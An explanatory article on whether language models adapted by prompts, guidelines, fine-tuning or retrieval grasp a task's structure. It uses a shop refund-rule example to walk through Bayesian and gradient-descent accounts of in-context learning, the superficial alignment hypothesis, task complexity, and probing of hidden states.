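# What language models learn from prompts, guidelines, fine-tuning and retrieved documents: surface knowledge or internal task structure

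## What it means for a model to grasp a task, and four ways of giving it one

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Companies and researchers use these models for particular jobs, such as answering a shop's customers or sorting news reports into categories. They can give a model the details of a job by describing it in a prompt, supplying a written rulebook, training the model further, or connecting the model to a collection of documents. Any of these can produce an assistant that sounds competent. It is much harder to tell whether the model has formed something internally that works the way the task works, or has only picked up phrases to repeat and habits that the right words trigger. The difference matters when a case comes up that nobody foresaw.

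### How a language model produces text

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook, define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. Given the opening "So long and thanks for", their example model assigns "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33, with smaller shares for other words. A program draws one word at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Repeating that step produces a whole answer. (The units are really tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most English words make one token each, while a German sentence of 12 words in the same book takes 27.)

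A language model can answer a question by continuing the text because its training text contains many questions followed by answers. If a prompt, the text a user sends, asks who wrote "The Origin of Species", the most likely next word is "Charles", and the most likely word after that is "Darwin".

The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers inside the network that training sets. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has 405 billion of them, and its developers trained it on more than 15 trillion tokens. In pretraining, developers have the network predict each next token in enormous amounts of web text, and after each error they adjust the weights to make the right token more likely. The result is a base model. Developers usually continue training it on instructions paired with good responses, then on pairs of responses of which people preferred one, and then on problems with checkable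 answers, where reinforcement learning rewards correct solutions. Fine-tuning means any further training of this sort, by imitation or by reward, that changes the weights. After training, answering users' questions doesn't change the weights, which stay fixed unless somebody trains the model again.

The activity inside the network does change from prompt to prompt. Most current models use a design called the transformer. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) explain it by following a single token through the model. The model first turns the token into a list of numbers that carries its general meaning and its position in the text. The list then passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to it. Part of each layer consists of attention heads, which fetch information from earlier tokens; the rest works on the token's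 own list. The word "bank" might start with numbers that suit a financial institution. If "water", "mud" and "fish" come before it, attention heads add that information, and the later layers hold numbers that suit a riverbank. Researchers call the list at a given layer a hidden state. At the end, the model converts the last token's hidden state into a score for every possible next token, and the scores into probabilities.

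A rule that influences a model's answer can therefore come from either the weights or the prompt. In both cases it has to act through the hidden states, so researchers study those states to find out how a model understands a task.

### Four ways to give a shop's assistant its refund rule

Suppose a shop's handbook allows refunds for 30 days after delivery, but most shops count from purchase, and so does a model without other information. A customer buys a lamp on 1 March, receives it on 11 March and asks for a refund on 5 April. The refund period would have ended on 31 March if counted from purchase, but under the shop's rule it runs until 10 April, so the customer should get the money back. Of the four ways to give the model this rule, only fine-tuning changes its weights, while prompts, guidelines and retrieved documents change only the text it works from.

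The easiest option is to put an instruction in the system prompt, the text that the operator places before every conversation. The shop's instruction could be "refunds within 30 days, counting from delivery." The shop can also include demonstrations, which are worked cases with the dates and the correct decision. It has to choose cases that show which date matters. A toaster returned a week after purchase doesn't, because it qualifies whether the 30 days are counted from purchase or from delivery. Jurafsky and Martin call both methods in-context learning, because they change the context and the network's activity but not the weights. Many researchers use the term only for demonstrations. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, argue for extending it to instructions, role descriptions and anything else in the context that improves later predictions.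 They also think the field has paid too little attention to how flexibly a model can apply what it learns this way.

A shop with many exceptions will want to supply its whole handbook. A longer body of rules or definitions like this is a guideline, and social science codebooks give researchers existing examples to study. According to *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (2026), a codebook specifies categories and the boundaries between them, which gives human coders measurement rules to follow. Writing a codebook takes expertise and many revisions, and people need training to apply it consistently. Much of the appeal of using a model instead comes from this difficulty. The model receives a handbook as prompt text, just as it would a one-line instruction, but the handbook is harder to use. The refund clause may be on page 31, between a definition of "delivery" and an exception for sale goods.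 The model has to find the clause, connect it with the others, and apply it in place of the usual answer.

Fine-tuning puts the rule into the weights. The shop could collect a few thousand conversations in which staff counted correctly from delivery, and train the model to make those replies more likely. Or it could let the model generate its own replies, have a program check each decision against the dates, and reward the correct ones. With a common method called LoRA, the shop would only need to train a small add-on. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) notes that such an add-on amounts to less than 1% of the model's parameters. After training, the prompt need not mention refunds, but the shop no longer has a line of text to inspect or correct. If the refund period drops to 14 days, the shop has to retrain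 the model or hope that an instruction overrides the training.

With retrieval, a search program selects material for each question and places it in the prompt. When the lamp's owner writes in, the program might fetch the refund clause, or a few similar past cases with the staff's decisions. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (Mishra, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) ranks stored examples by a numerical measure of similarity to the new text and puts the closest 8 to 20 in the prompt, depending on the task. Retrieval keeps the rule in readable form, but the shop no longer decides exactly what the model gets. If half the archive dates from years when the shop counted from purchase, the prompt may well contain the current clause and several decisions that contradict it.

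### Five tests, from repeating a rule to relying on it

"Grasp" needs a meaning that somebody can check. Beckmann and Queloz start from the idea, common in philosophy, that understanding a subject means seeing how its parts connect. They advise against asking whether language models as a class have this understanding, because a single model contains both crude mechanisms, such as memorised fragments of text, and much more structured ones. It is more useful to ask which of these mechanisms a model uses for a given task. The tests below address that question for the refund rule. They become stricter, with each test ruling out an explanation that the previous one did not.

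| Test | In the shop | What could still explain a pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repeat the rule | Asked about refunds, the assistant replies "30 days from delivery". | The model copied a phrase. |
| Apply it to a familiar case | The assistant accepts a toaster a week after purchase. | Either way of counting gives this answer. |
| Follow it against habit | The assistant accepts the lamp on 5 April. | The model has a narrow trigger for cases of just this form. |
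| Combine it with other rules | An order arrives in two parcels, on 11 and 20 March 2026. Other clauses count delivery from the last parcel and move a Sunday deadline to Monday. The assistant arrives at Monday 20 April. | Training covered very similar combinations. |
| Rely on an internal state | A researcher alters the hidden state that stands for the start date, and the deadline moves to match. | The model may use a different mechanism for other questions. |

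A language model may be unable to use a rule it can state, whereas a person who can state a simple rule can usually use it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a "knowing-doing gap", in which a model writes out the correct algorithm for a problem and then fails to execute it. The reverse also seems possible. A fine-tuned assistant might get every deadline right but misstate the rule when a customer asks for it. Passing a harder test therefore does not guarantee passing an easier one.

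Ordinary accuracy scores mostly measure familiar cases. Mishra and colleagues point out that a category's name, its written definition and the demonstrations normally all imply the same answer, so a high score doesn't show which one the model relied on. Only a case like the lamp, where they imply different answers, can show this. One such case is not enough, because an assistant that approves every refund would pass it. The shop should ask again about the same lamp on 12 April, two days past the handbook's deadline, and expect a refusal.

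Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, define combination as building new skills out of known components, and say that researchers often confuse it with handling longer problems. An order for ten lamps, for example, is longer than an order for one but needs no new combination of rules. The distinction also matters for a theoretical reason. A learner that masters the parts of a combined task separately can reuse them. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) analyses a learner that ignores how the task breaks down into parts, and finds that its error grows in proportion to the number of steps.

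All of these tests use only the model's answers, which in principle cannot show whether it grasps the task. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that imitates intelligence by looking up every reply in a gigantic table, and such a table could contain the right replies about split parcels and Sundays. The last test therefore examines the model's hidden states. A researcher could train a probe, a small classifier, to read off from them which date starts the refund period. If the probe succeeds, the information is present, but the model might not use it to produce its answer. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) call a representation deployable in a given context if it plays a causal role in the response, and inert if it plays none, even though a researcher can decode it.

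To test whether a hidden state plays a causal role, researchers change it and see how the answer changes. Beckmann and Queloz describe a 2024 case in which Anthropic's researchers found a pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. When they forced the pattern to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it said it was the bridge. This shows that the pattern can change answers, but it is weaker evidence of what the pattern does at ordinary strength. For the refund rule, a researcher would want a smaller intervention that replaces the delivery date with the purchase date inside the model and moves the deadline from 10 April to 31 March without changing anything else. This requires access to the hidden states, which companies that sell closed models generally do not provide, so a shop that rents such a model can only test its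 answers.

### Three views of what adaptation does

Researchers disagree about how far adaptation takes a model on tests like these. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, offer useful terms for this dispute, based on which behaviours a model can produce in practice with limited attempts and computation. Elicitation makes some of those behaviours more frequent, while capability creation, or acquisition, brings new ones within reach. The training method alone is not enough to tell which has happened, since imitation can pass on behaviours the model would never have produced on its own, and reinforcement learning may only amplify what was already there.

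On one view, adaptation is nearly all elicitation, meaning that it selects among knowledge and skills the model already has from pretraining. The best-known version is the superficial alignment hypothesis, which, as Vergara-Browne and colleagues quote it, holds that alignment teaches a model "which subdistribution of formats should be used" with users. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) draws the strong conclusion that neither later training nor clever prompting can raise the performance ceiling set by pretraining. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) summarises this view of reinforcement learning as the claim that it converts rare successes into reliable behaviour. On this view the refund rule is an easy case, because the web is full of shop policies, some of which presumably count from delivery, and a line in the prompt is enough to pick out that variant.

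Others hold that context and training can build new structure in a model. Suppose a user tells a model about a new product called "strawberry". Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, write that the model would ideally change its representation of the word to fit the product and set the fruit aside. They argue that models can do this kind of thing, and that with enough context a model reorganises its internal representations around relations that pretraining never contained. They draw on a theory in which a concept's meaning is its role among other concepts, so a new role gives it a new meaning. *Composition-RL* (2026) suggests that training on problems composed of simpler ones may also teach a model new skills. A shop that counts its 30 days from the moment a courier's photograph reaches the warehouse has arguably invented a concept, and on this view the model can form a matching one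 from the handbook.

The remaining view is that models often hold part of the right structure and fail to use it. Lepori and colleagues locate the difficulty in deployment, meaning that a model may encode what the context defines and still be unable to use it for the next task. *Knowing Without Naming* (2026) borrows the distinction between availability and accessibility from memory research to describe a model that recognises the right word, and can produce it after a small hint, but cannot produce it on demand. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) describes a "knowledge-action gap" between what a classifier can read inside a model and what the model answers. This view doesn't directly conflict with the other two, because the unused structure could have come from pretraining or from the prompt. In the shop example, the hidden states might mark 11 March as the start of the refund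 period while the reply refuses the refund because the customer missed a 31 March deadline. The owner would see only the refusal and might well rewrite a clause that the model had already encoded correctly.

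## What theory says a prompt or a small weight change can do

A line in the prompt may select a way of counting refunds that the model already knows, or it may lead the model to work out the rule from scratch. Theorists have described both explanations mathematically and tried to do something similar for fine-tuning. Most of the proofs concern idealised models, and many of the experiments use very small ones.

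### Choosing among tasks the model already knows

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, start from the fact that the sentences in a document are related, so a model has to infer what kind of document it is reading to predict the next word well. A short online biography, for example, usually gives a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. The model makes the same kind of inference when a prompt reads "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was". Ordinary documents aren't written this way, but these lines are most likely to come from biographies, so the model continues with "Polish".

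On this account the prediction is an average over all the tasks the model knows, and each task counts according to how probable the prompt makes it:

p(output | prompt) = sum over tasks of p(output | task, prompt) × p(task | prompt)

By Bayes' rule, the last factor is proportional to the task's prior (how common the task was in pretraining) multiplied by how likely the prompt would be if that were the task.

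Suppose a tenth of the shops in the pretraining text counted the refund period from delivery and the rest counted it from purchase. A demonstration shows a customer who asked for a refund 35 days after purchase, 25 days after delivery, and got it. Shops that count from delivery approve 80% of such requests, while those that count from purchase approve 20%, as goodwill. The demonstration is therefore four times as likely under the delivery rule. Each demonstration like it multiplies the odds in favor of that rule by four, from 1:9 to 4:9 after one, 16:9 after two and 64:9 after three.

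| Demonstrations | Probability of the delivery rule, prior 0.1 | Prior 0.001 | Prior 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.001 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.004 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.016 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0 |

With a prior of 0.1, three demonstrations raise the chance that the model approves the next such request from 0.26 to 0.73. A toaster returned after a week is equally likely under both rules, so a hundred such examples would leave the probability of the delivery rule at 0.1. The same calculation applies to an explicit instruction. If the words "counting from delivery" are a thousand times more likely in documents from shops that count from delivery than in documents from other shops, one sentence containing them raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.99.

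Xie and colleagues prove that predictions become optimal as the number of demonstrations grows, if the right task differs enough from the others to outweigh the confusion caused by the prompt's unnatural format. They built a small artificial language with five underlying concepts and trained models on it from scratch. In one version, accuracy on prompts with 64 demonstrations rose from 60% to 85% when the transformer grew from 4 to 16 layers.

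### Tasks with a prior of zero

The last column of the table stays at zero because multiplying zero by any number gives zero. If a model can only select, no number of demonstrations will make it select a task with a prior of zero. Xie and colleagues tested this in their artificial language with prompts drawn from five concepts that were absent from the pretraining data, and in-context learning failed. But a task with a prior of one in a million needs only ten demonstrations of the strength used above to reach even odds.

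Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, work out the limits of prompting an ideal Bayesian predictor. If the target is a single task with a prior probability above zero, some long enough prompt makes the predictor as good as one built for that task. Prompting can fail if the target task requires behaviour unlike anything in the pretraining mixture, or if the target is a mixture of tasks, even when the predictor knows every task in it.

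To illustrate the mixture problem, they trained small networks to predict flips of coins with random biases, then adapted them to a source that uses a coin with a 20% chance of heads half the time and one with an 80% chance otherwise. A good predictor of this source considers only those two biases. A prompt of coin flips can't produce that state, because more flips only narrow the network's estimate toward a single bias. Soft prompts, which are lists of numbers fed in where token representations would go, steered the networks much better than any real sequence of the same length, but they did not overcome this limit, whereas changing the weights could.

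It is hard to say which real tasks have a prior of zero. Genewein and colleagues don't count a coin as new just because its exact bias never came up in training, since the network learned about coins of every bias. They concede that novelty is difficult to define for a frontier model, because nobody can write down its pretraining distribution. Xie and colleagues suggest that a model might reach some unseen concepts by recombining parts it learned separately. For example, pretraining may contain no document about a shop that counts days from the moment a courier's photograph reaches the warehouse. A model still gives that rule some probability if it has learned the pattern "count so many days from some event" and can treat the photograph's arrival as an event, but not if it stored each refund policy as a separate item. The Bayesian account alone therefore doesn't favour the view that adaptation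 is nearly all elicitation, because the result depends on how finely pretraining divided tasks into parts.

On this account, the model weighs a prompt as evidence against its prior, so the best prompt need not look like a typical sample of the task. *Why is prompting hard?* (2025) gives the example of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, for which a sequence with 70% heads is not always the best prompt. Suppose pretraining left a model expecting balanced coins, as strongly as if it had already seen five heads and five tails. A prompt of ten flips would then need nine heads for the model to predict heads at 70%. Someone who builds a prompt from a representative sample of past cases may have the same problem, and can't calculate a better selection without knowing the pretraining data.

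Real models are only roughly Bayesian. If the order of the examples carries no information, a Bayesian learner's predictions should not drift in a predictable direction as it sees more of them. Statisticians call this the martingale property, and *AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence that language models violate it. Genewein and colleagues argue that models will approach the Bayesian ideal as they improve, but say current ones may fall short for reasons that include limited data and imperfect training.

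### Running a learning algorithm inside the network

The rival account holds that a model can fit a new rule to the demonstrations while it processes them. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, show how this could work in a single attention layer. Gradient descent is the standard way to train a network: measure the error, then nudge each weight in the direction that reduces it. For a linear rule y = Wx that starts at W = 0, one step on N examples gives

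new W = (step size / N) × sum of y × x over the examples

and the prediction for a new input x′ is the new W times x′. Put differently, the prediction adds up the examples' answers, weighting each by the product of its own input with the new one. An attention head does much the same thing when it compares the current token with earlier ones and adds up what it fetches from them.

With two demonstrations, 1 → 3 and 2 → 6, the products of input and output are 3 and 12, and their average is 7.5. A step size of 0.4 gives W = 3, so for the input 4 the layer outputs 12. The network's activity now encodes the rule "multiply by three" without any change to the stored weights.

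To make the proof work, Von Oswald and colleagues leave out the softmax, which normally turns attention scores into shares that add up to one. They also pack each input and its answer into one token, though they find that trained networks can do this themselves in their early layers. When they trained such networks on linear regression problems, the learned weights matched the construction or behaved very similarly. They hypothesise that language models learn in context by related mechanisms, but expect their result to explain "a limited part of a complex process".

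Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, show how more standard transformers can implement gradient descent and ridge regression, a method that fits a line while keeping its coefficients small. These constructions only prove that suitable weights exist, so they also trained a 16-layer transformer on linear problems, with 40 input-output pairs in each prompt. On noise-free problems with eight input variables, its predictions agreed closely with ordinary least squares, the textbook method, and less well with a single step of gradient descent. They could also decode the fitted coefficients from the later layers, although the model may not use them to make its predictions.

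These experiments don't contradict the Bayesian account. Akyürek and colleagues found that the largest networks behaved like Bayesian estimators, as expected, because they had trained them on random linear rules drawn from a distribution that covers every possible set of coefficients, so no new line had a prior of zero. Bayesian inference describes which predictions a well-trained model should make, and gradient descent is one procedure that might compute them. The accounts differ on how much a model can fit at run time. A network that has learned a general fitting procedure can handle endless rules that weren't in its training data, while one that has stored a list of tasks can only pick from the list. Neither group showed which of these better describes a large language model applying a refund policy. Both trained their networks for in-context learning on number problems, whereas a language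 model learns from ordinary text.

### Recognising a task and learning one

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) tested actual language models to separate task recognition from task learning in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*. Task recognition means identifying a familiar task from the demonstrations and then relying on what the model learned in pretraining. Task learning means learning a new mapping from inputs to labels. Ordinary demonstrations allow both, so the researchers altered the labels. In one condition they assigned labels at random, so a glowing film review might be labeled "negative". These demonstrations still show that the task is sentiment classification, but they contain no usable mapping. In another condition they removed all descriptions of the task and replaced the labels with arbitrary symbols, such as 0 and 1, which they reassigned for every prompt.

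The experiments used 16 classification datasets and models from the GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT families. With random labels, even a GPT-3 model with 350 million parameters scored about 10 points above chance after eight examples, but larger models and more examples brought hardly any improvement. With arbitrary symbols as labels, large models improved steadily as they got more examples, while small models did poorly however many they got. The 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 and the 66-billion-parameter OPT needed only 16 examples to match their scores with correct, natural labels. The gains were smaller on the harder task of judging whether one sentence follows from another.

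Large models in 2023 could therefore do more than recognise a task from its surface. It is uncertain how much more, because the symbols change only the names of the categories. A model that infers that 1 stands for "positive" can still use the concept of a positive review it learned in pretraining. Pan and colleagues admit that what they call task learning might be an advanced form of recognition. A stricter test would change the boundary between the categories, as the shop does when it moves the start of the refund period.

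The two abilities may also interfere with each other. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, tracked both during pretraining and found that they compete, and that in-context learning tends to be worse when the competition is stronger.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis and its critics

Fine-tuning can in principle teach a model a task to which it had assigned zero prior probability, because this changes the predictor itself. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu et al., 2023), which introduced the superficial alignment hypothesis, argued that fine-tuning doesn't usually do anything so drastic.

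If later training mostly teaches a model which format to answer in, a few examples should be enough. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a LLaMA base model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and responses. On 300 test prompts, crowd workers rated its answers equal to or better than those of GPT-4 in 43% of comparisons, Google's Bard in 58%, and DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback, in 65%. It also did better than a model of the same size trained on 52,000 examples. Adding 30 example dialogues greatly improved its conversations over several turns.

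People's preferences between chat answers are a poor guide to whether a model can do a particular job. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on the same 1,000 LIMA examples, and separately on 1,000 examples from GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. The LIMA version solved 14.7% of the test problems and the maths version 46.5%. But when GPT-4o judged the responses with LIMA's own comparison prompt, it preferred the LIMA version on 84.4% of the problems and the maths version on 0.24%, apparently because the LIMA version's style was chattier.

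"Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis" sorts models' mistakes by type. About 100 examples were enough to eliminate most formatting errors, while reasoning errors kept falling as the training set grew. The paper calls the hypothesis an over-simplification at best, because accuracy in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models followed a power law in the number of examples, without the early plateau it took the hypothesis to predict.

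Their results rule out the idea that 100 or 1,000 examples bring out everything a model can do. They are weaker evidence that the extra training taught the models to reason. Raghavendra and colleagues acknowledge that a model might instead be learning to apply reasoning it already had. If eliciting that reasoning were gradual and needed many examples, it would produce the same rising curve.

### How much has to be added to a model

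Vergara-Browne and colleagues blame part of this dispute on undefined words such as "knowledge" and "capabilities". They replace them with a quantity called task complexity:

C(T at score d | model) = length in bits of the shortest program that scores at least d on task T when it has access to the model

The program includes everything added to the model, such as a script, a prompt, training examples or adapter weights. C(T at score d) is the length of the shortest program that reaches score d on task T without the model, and the difference between the two lengths is the information that the model contains about the task. The hypothesis is then that, for many tasks of practical interest, the shortest program is very long without a pretrained model and short with one. Because the definition includes the target score, a model can need only a short program to reach 70% accuracy but a long one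 to reach 80%.

Researchers had defended the hypothesis by pointing to small training sets, small adapters or the power of a good prompt. Vergara-Browne and colleagues treat these as three ways of writing a short program. The program can contain a compressed prompt that it places before each question, compressed training examples that it uses to fine-tune the model when it starts, or the finished weights of an adapter. They compress text with the model itself, so text the model predicts well takes up little space. In general, prompts scored best among the shortest programs, training examples among those of medium length, and adapters among the longest.

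The unadapted base models, SmolLM3 3B and two sizes of Olmo 3, solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised Olmo 3 32B's score to 72.2%. A program of 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%, and much longer ones barely improved on that, so most of the gain came from the first half-kilobyte. This partly reconciles LIMA with its critics, because a little information can improve a model greatly and still leave it far from its best.

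Pretraining made good performance on GSM8K possible, and post-training greatly shortened the program needed to reach it. With random weights, no program tested on an Olmo 3 7B network scored above 1.1%. After pretraining, the best program reached 67.6% but was about five million bits long. The pretrained SmolLM3 3B levelled off only at 50 billion bits, roughly the size of the whole model. Once the models had also gone through post-training (the developers' later rounds of instruction and reward training), extending programs beyond about 10,000 bits made little difference. The developers had included GSM8K training material in the post-training of both models, so part of the effect may be direct practice on these problems.

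These lengths are upper bounds, because no general procedure can find the shortest program. They also leave out the data and computation needed to find the program. The maths adapters, for instance, were trained on 395,000 examples, which don't count towards an adapter's length. A shop with only a handful of cases would be very unlikely to produce the same small file.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure the training run instead. Before the model trains on each example, they count the bits needed to encode the right answer using the model's current predictions. An answer the model gives a 50% chance takes one bit, and an answer it gives a 25% chance takes two. They add these up over the first pass through the data, then subtract the bits the finished model would need for the same number of new examples. If ten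 refund decisions take 6 bits in total during training, and the finished model needs 0.2 bits for each new one, the model has absorbed 6 − 2 = 4 bits of usable information from training. If the shop had decided at random, new decisions would take as many bits after training as before, and the result would be close to zero.

They want such a measure because a latent ability and an absent one can look identical before training. If the untrained assistant gets every delivery-rule case wrong, the shop can't tell whether the model lacks the rule or just doesn't use it. They argue that the information a model absorbs grows differently with more data in the two cases. Small values of the measure need careful interpretation, though. If a model gives equal probability to 1,024 possible rules and a single example fits only one of them, that example removes ten bits of uncertainty.

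### When training brings something new within reach

In May 2026 Li and Liu proposed a way to separate elicitation from creation that borrows the idea of free energy from physics. Many forms of reinforcement learning reward good answers while penalising the model for moving away from its starting point. The best possible compromise has a simple form:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

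where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the base model counts from delivery in 1% of its replies, and the shop gives those replies a reward of 1 and all others 0. With β = 1 the share rises only to 2.7%. With β = 0.2 it becomes 60%, and with β = 0.1 it is 99.6%. So a sudden jump in performance is compatible with mere reweighting of what was already there. Li and Liu show that imitation fits the same formula if one treats an answer as rewarding to the extent that it is more common in the training examples than in the base model's output.

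The formula has the same shape as Bayes' rule, with the base model's probability as the prior and the reward as the evidence, and it has the same blind spot. An answer with an old probability of zero keeps a new probability of zero. Strictly speaking, language models give almost every string of tokens some tiny probability, which is why Li and Liu go by what a model can produce on a realistic budget. They distinguish four situations:

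- The base model already produces the behaviour regularly, as with a polite tone, and training makes it dependable.
- The behaviour is rare but turns up in repeated sampling, like a delivery-rule reply in one attempt out of 200. Training can make it common, and this is still elicitation.
- Success requires a chain of unlikely steps. If the split-parcel case takes four steps and the model gets each right one time in ten, it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts. Rewarding final answers rarely gets started here, whereas search, tools or rewards for single steps can help.
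- The model has no realistic way to the behaviour at all, for instance because it depends on a fact found only in the shop's own files. Somebody has to supply new information.

Li and Liu argue that reinforcement learning can create abilities when developers combine it with something that changes which attempts the model makes. This is their answer to the objection that reinforcement learning plainly does create abilities. Experiments that compare models before and after such training provide evidence on whether this happens in practice.

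A weakness of the proposal, which the paper largely concedes, is that what counts as within reach depends on the budget. A behaviour that appears once in 10,000 attempts is accessible to a laboratory that samples 100,000 times, but practically absent for one that samples 100 times. The same training run could then count as elicitation for the first and creation for the second. The formula also treats each prompt separately, with no term for the effect of training on one prompt on the answers to another. In a real network all prompts share the same weights, so rewarding correct answers about lamps may change answers about split parcels.

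### Why a short program need not mean shallow behaviour

Fine-tuning that adds little information does not necessarily produce shallow behaviour. In Vergara-Browne and colleagues' translation experiment, a program of 3,992 bits, about 500 bytes, raised Olmo 3 7B's English-to-French score from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. French vocabulary and grammar can't fit into 500 bytes, so they were already in the weights, and the program only had to bring them into use. Other researchers have switched a model from one task to another by inserting a single pattern of activity, called a function vector. The small size of a trigger doesn't show whether it activates complex internal structure or a stock of memorised phrases.

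The inference also fails in the other direction. A lookup table of 100,000 past orders and their refund decisions would be a long program but useless for an order that isn't in it.

Donoway and colleagues say that their measure concerns predictions, not a model's internal representations. Knowing which layers fine-tuning changes doesn't settle what a model has learned either. Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found that it altered the last layers of OLMo 2 and Mistral models most and left the middle ones fairly stable. This could mean that fine-tuning put existing computations to a new use or that it merely changed the models' wording.

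Two shops might train adapters of the same size. In one shop's assistant, the adapter feeds the delivery date into a general routine for calculating deadlines. In the other's, it makes the assistant more likely to approve a refund whenever a customer mentions a delivery date. Both assistants refund the lamp on 5 April, but only the second refunds it on 12 April, after the deadline.

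## What probes find in a model's hidden states

To find out which of the two shops' assistants actually calculates deadlines, researchers could start by training a probe on each one's hidden states. Probes are easy to train and often score well, but a high score can be much weaker evidence than it seems.

### How researchers train and check a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the assistant's hidden states show which date starts the refund period. She collects 2,000 prompts, half with a handbook that counts from delivery and half with one that counts from purchase. She runs the model on each prompt, saves the last token's hidden state at layer 20, and labels it "delivery" or "purchase". A linear probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by its own weight, adds up the results, and predicts "delivery" if the total is above some threshold. She fits the probe's weights on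 1,500 of the prompts, without changing the model, and tests the probe on the other 500.

If the probe gets 98% right, the model may have computed which date counts. But one handbook may use the word "delivery" more often, a difference the probe could detect in the hidden states. The probe may also have learned the task from its own training labels.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a check for the last possibility. They trained a probe on ELMo, an early language model, to predict parts of speech, using 45 tags such as noun and verb. They then assigned each word one of the 45 tags at random, so that "cat" might always count as an adverb, and trained the same kind of probe to predict those tags. Random tags have nothing to do with grammar, so the probe must recognise each word and memorise its tag. Hewitt and Liang call the difference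 between the two probes' scores selectivity.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes perform about equally well on the real tags. But the larger network can memorise almost any labelling, so its 97.3% accuracy is poor evidence that ELMo represents grammar.

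Low selectivity is hard to interpret too. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe scored 74.48% on random tags, although the paper's other experiments suggested that this kind of probe learns little by itself. The paper considers the explanation that hidden states also identify individual words, which would help a probe predict both random and real tags.

A control is useful only if it tests for the shortcut a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will produce the right answer when researchers insert it into a run without reasoning. States from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. To account for this, the control shuffles the labels among states at the same position. On a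 scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1, the real probes beat the shuffled ones by about 0.26 on average in Qwen 2.5 7B and by about 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B. The refund researcher could do something similar with two handbooks that contain the same words in a different order.

### Why almost anything is readable

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in a standard transformer two different prompts almost surely lead to different hidden states at the last token. Random initialisation followed by ordinary training has zero probability of producing weights that allow an exception. In billions of comparisons across six models, the researchers found no two prompts with the same state. They also wrote a program that recovers the exact prompt from the hidden states of all its tokens at one layer. It works from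 left to right, trying tokens from the vocabulary at each position until one gives the matching hidden state.

This means a powerful enough decoder could compute anything that follows from the prompt, including the refund deadline and the number of vowels in the customer's complaint, even if the model never computed either. Finding that a hidden state contains some information is therefore unremarkable. It is more interesting if a linear probe can extract the information, because a linear probe does little computation of its own.

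Even linear probes can succeed by picking up surface wording. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports a linear probe that distinguished two kinds of task at every layer of Chameleon-7B, a model for text and images, apparently from their wording. Interventions on the hidden states had their largest effect at layer 5, but the probe's results didn't single out that layer because it performed equally well at all of them.

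### A grid of words inside the model

To show that a prompt gave a model new structure, researchers need a structure that pretraining can't have supplied. Park and colleagues put unrelated words on a grid at random, for example:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Row 1 | apple | bird | car | egg |
| Row 2 | house | milk | plane | opera |
| Row 3 | box | sand | sun | mango |
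| Row 4 | rock | math | code | phone |

A program then moves around the grid, stepping to a random neighbouring word each time, and lists the words it visits, such as "apple bird milk sand sun plane opera". The model receives only this list and has to predict the next word. Any neighbour of the current word is correct.

Park and colleagues mainly tested Llama 3.1 8B. They averaged each word's hidden states over its recent occurrences and plotted the averages along the two directions in which they varied most. With a short list, the plot showed no grid. With a long enough list, words that were neighbours on the grid were close together in the plot, which looked like a somewhat distorted copy of the grid.

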